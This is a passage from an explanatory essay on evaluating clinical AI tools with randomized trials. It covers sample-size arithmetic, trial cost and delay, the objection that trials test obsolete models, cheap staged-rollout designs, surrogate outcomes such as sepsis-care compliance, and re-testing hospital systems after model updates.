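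A tool that people mostly ignored seems unlikely to have reduced burnout much. Clinicians knew whether they had the tool, and they rated their own burnout, so their ratings may have improved partly because they hoped it would help. Random assignment doesn't remove that problem. It is also too strong to say that clinicians rejected the tool, since two-thirds were still using it at least once a month at the end.

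### What trials cost, and whether they come too late

The main cost of a trial is people. For an outcome that affects a share *p*₁ of patients without the system and *p*₂ with it, the number needed in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference is roughly

*n* = 7.85 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

A trial needs about 2,300 patients per group to detect a fall from 2% to 1%, and about 73,000 per group to detect a fall from 2% to 1.8%. Penda's researchers added 50% because patients of the same clinician resemble each other, which would bring the total across both groups to about 220,000 for the smaller fall. They decided against extending their trial for this reason.

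Trials are also slow. The Swedish mammography trial enrolled its first woman in April 2021 and published its full results in January 2026. The Penda trial was faster, but it tested GPT-4o, and stronger models were available to clinics well before the results appeared in June 2026. Vendors therefore object that a trial always tests an obsolete product.

The objection has some force, since METR's repeat of its programmer trial with newer tools had a different result. But a better model would leave much of the problem in place at Penda, as in the Oxford chatbot trial, because most of Penda's urgent warnings were already appropriate and clinicians often didn't fully follow them. An old trial can also set a reasonable starting expectation. If a tool reduced treatment failure by at most a modest amount, the vendor of its successor should have to show why the new one does more.

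Trials can also be much cheaper and quicker than the Swedish one. A hospital that plans to introduce a tool in stages can randomly choose who gets it first, which costs little more than starting with the most enthusiastic department. UCLA's *Epic Generative Artificial Intelligence Chart Summarization Tool*, the registry entry for the chart-summary trial, describes 90 days of random assignment before the system-wide rollout. Penda sees over 1,000 patients a day, so it would reach 220,000 visits in about seven months. Following them all up would be the expensive part, but a hospital can avoid much of that expense by using outcomes it already records, such as deaths and readmissions.

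Measuring short-term outcomes also saves time, but they should be close to the benefit people want. For a sepsis alert, time to antibiotics is a reasonable choice, while compliance with a checklist is riskier. Boussina, Allison and Quintero (2026), in *Medical Record Abstraction for Quality Improvement in Sepsis Care Using Artificial Intelligence*, gave emergency doctors quick feedback from a language model on whether they had followed the US standard for sepsis care. Compliance was 83% with the feedback and 70% without it. The largest change was in an item about intravenous fluids that depends partly on how doctors document it, so some of the gain may have been better record-keeping. Deaths did not differ significantly, but the trial had 301 patients, too few to detect a realistic change in deaths.

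If an update changes the model but not the screens or alerts, a hospital can repeat its earlier accuracy tests and check that staff still respond to about the same share of alerts. But if a sepsis alert starts going to doctors instead of nurses, the hospital needs to compare outcomes again, even if the model is identical. A large hospital group could keep a few randomly chosen sites one version behind, except for safety fixes, to test each major update in a small trial.
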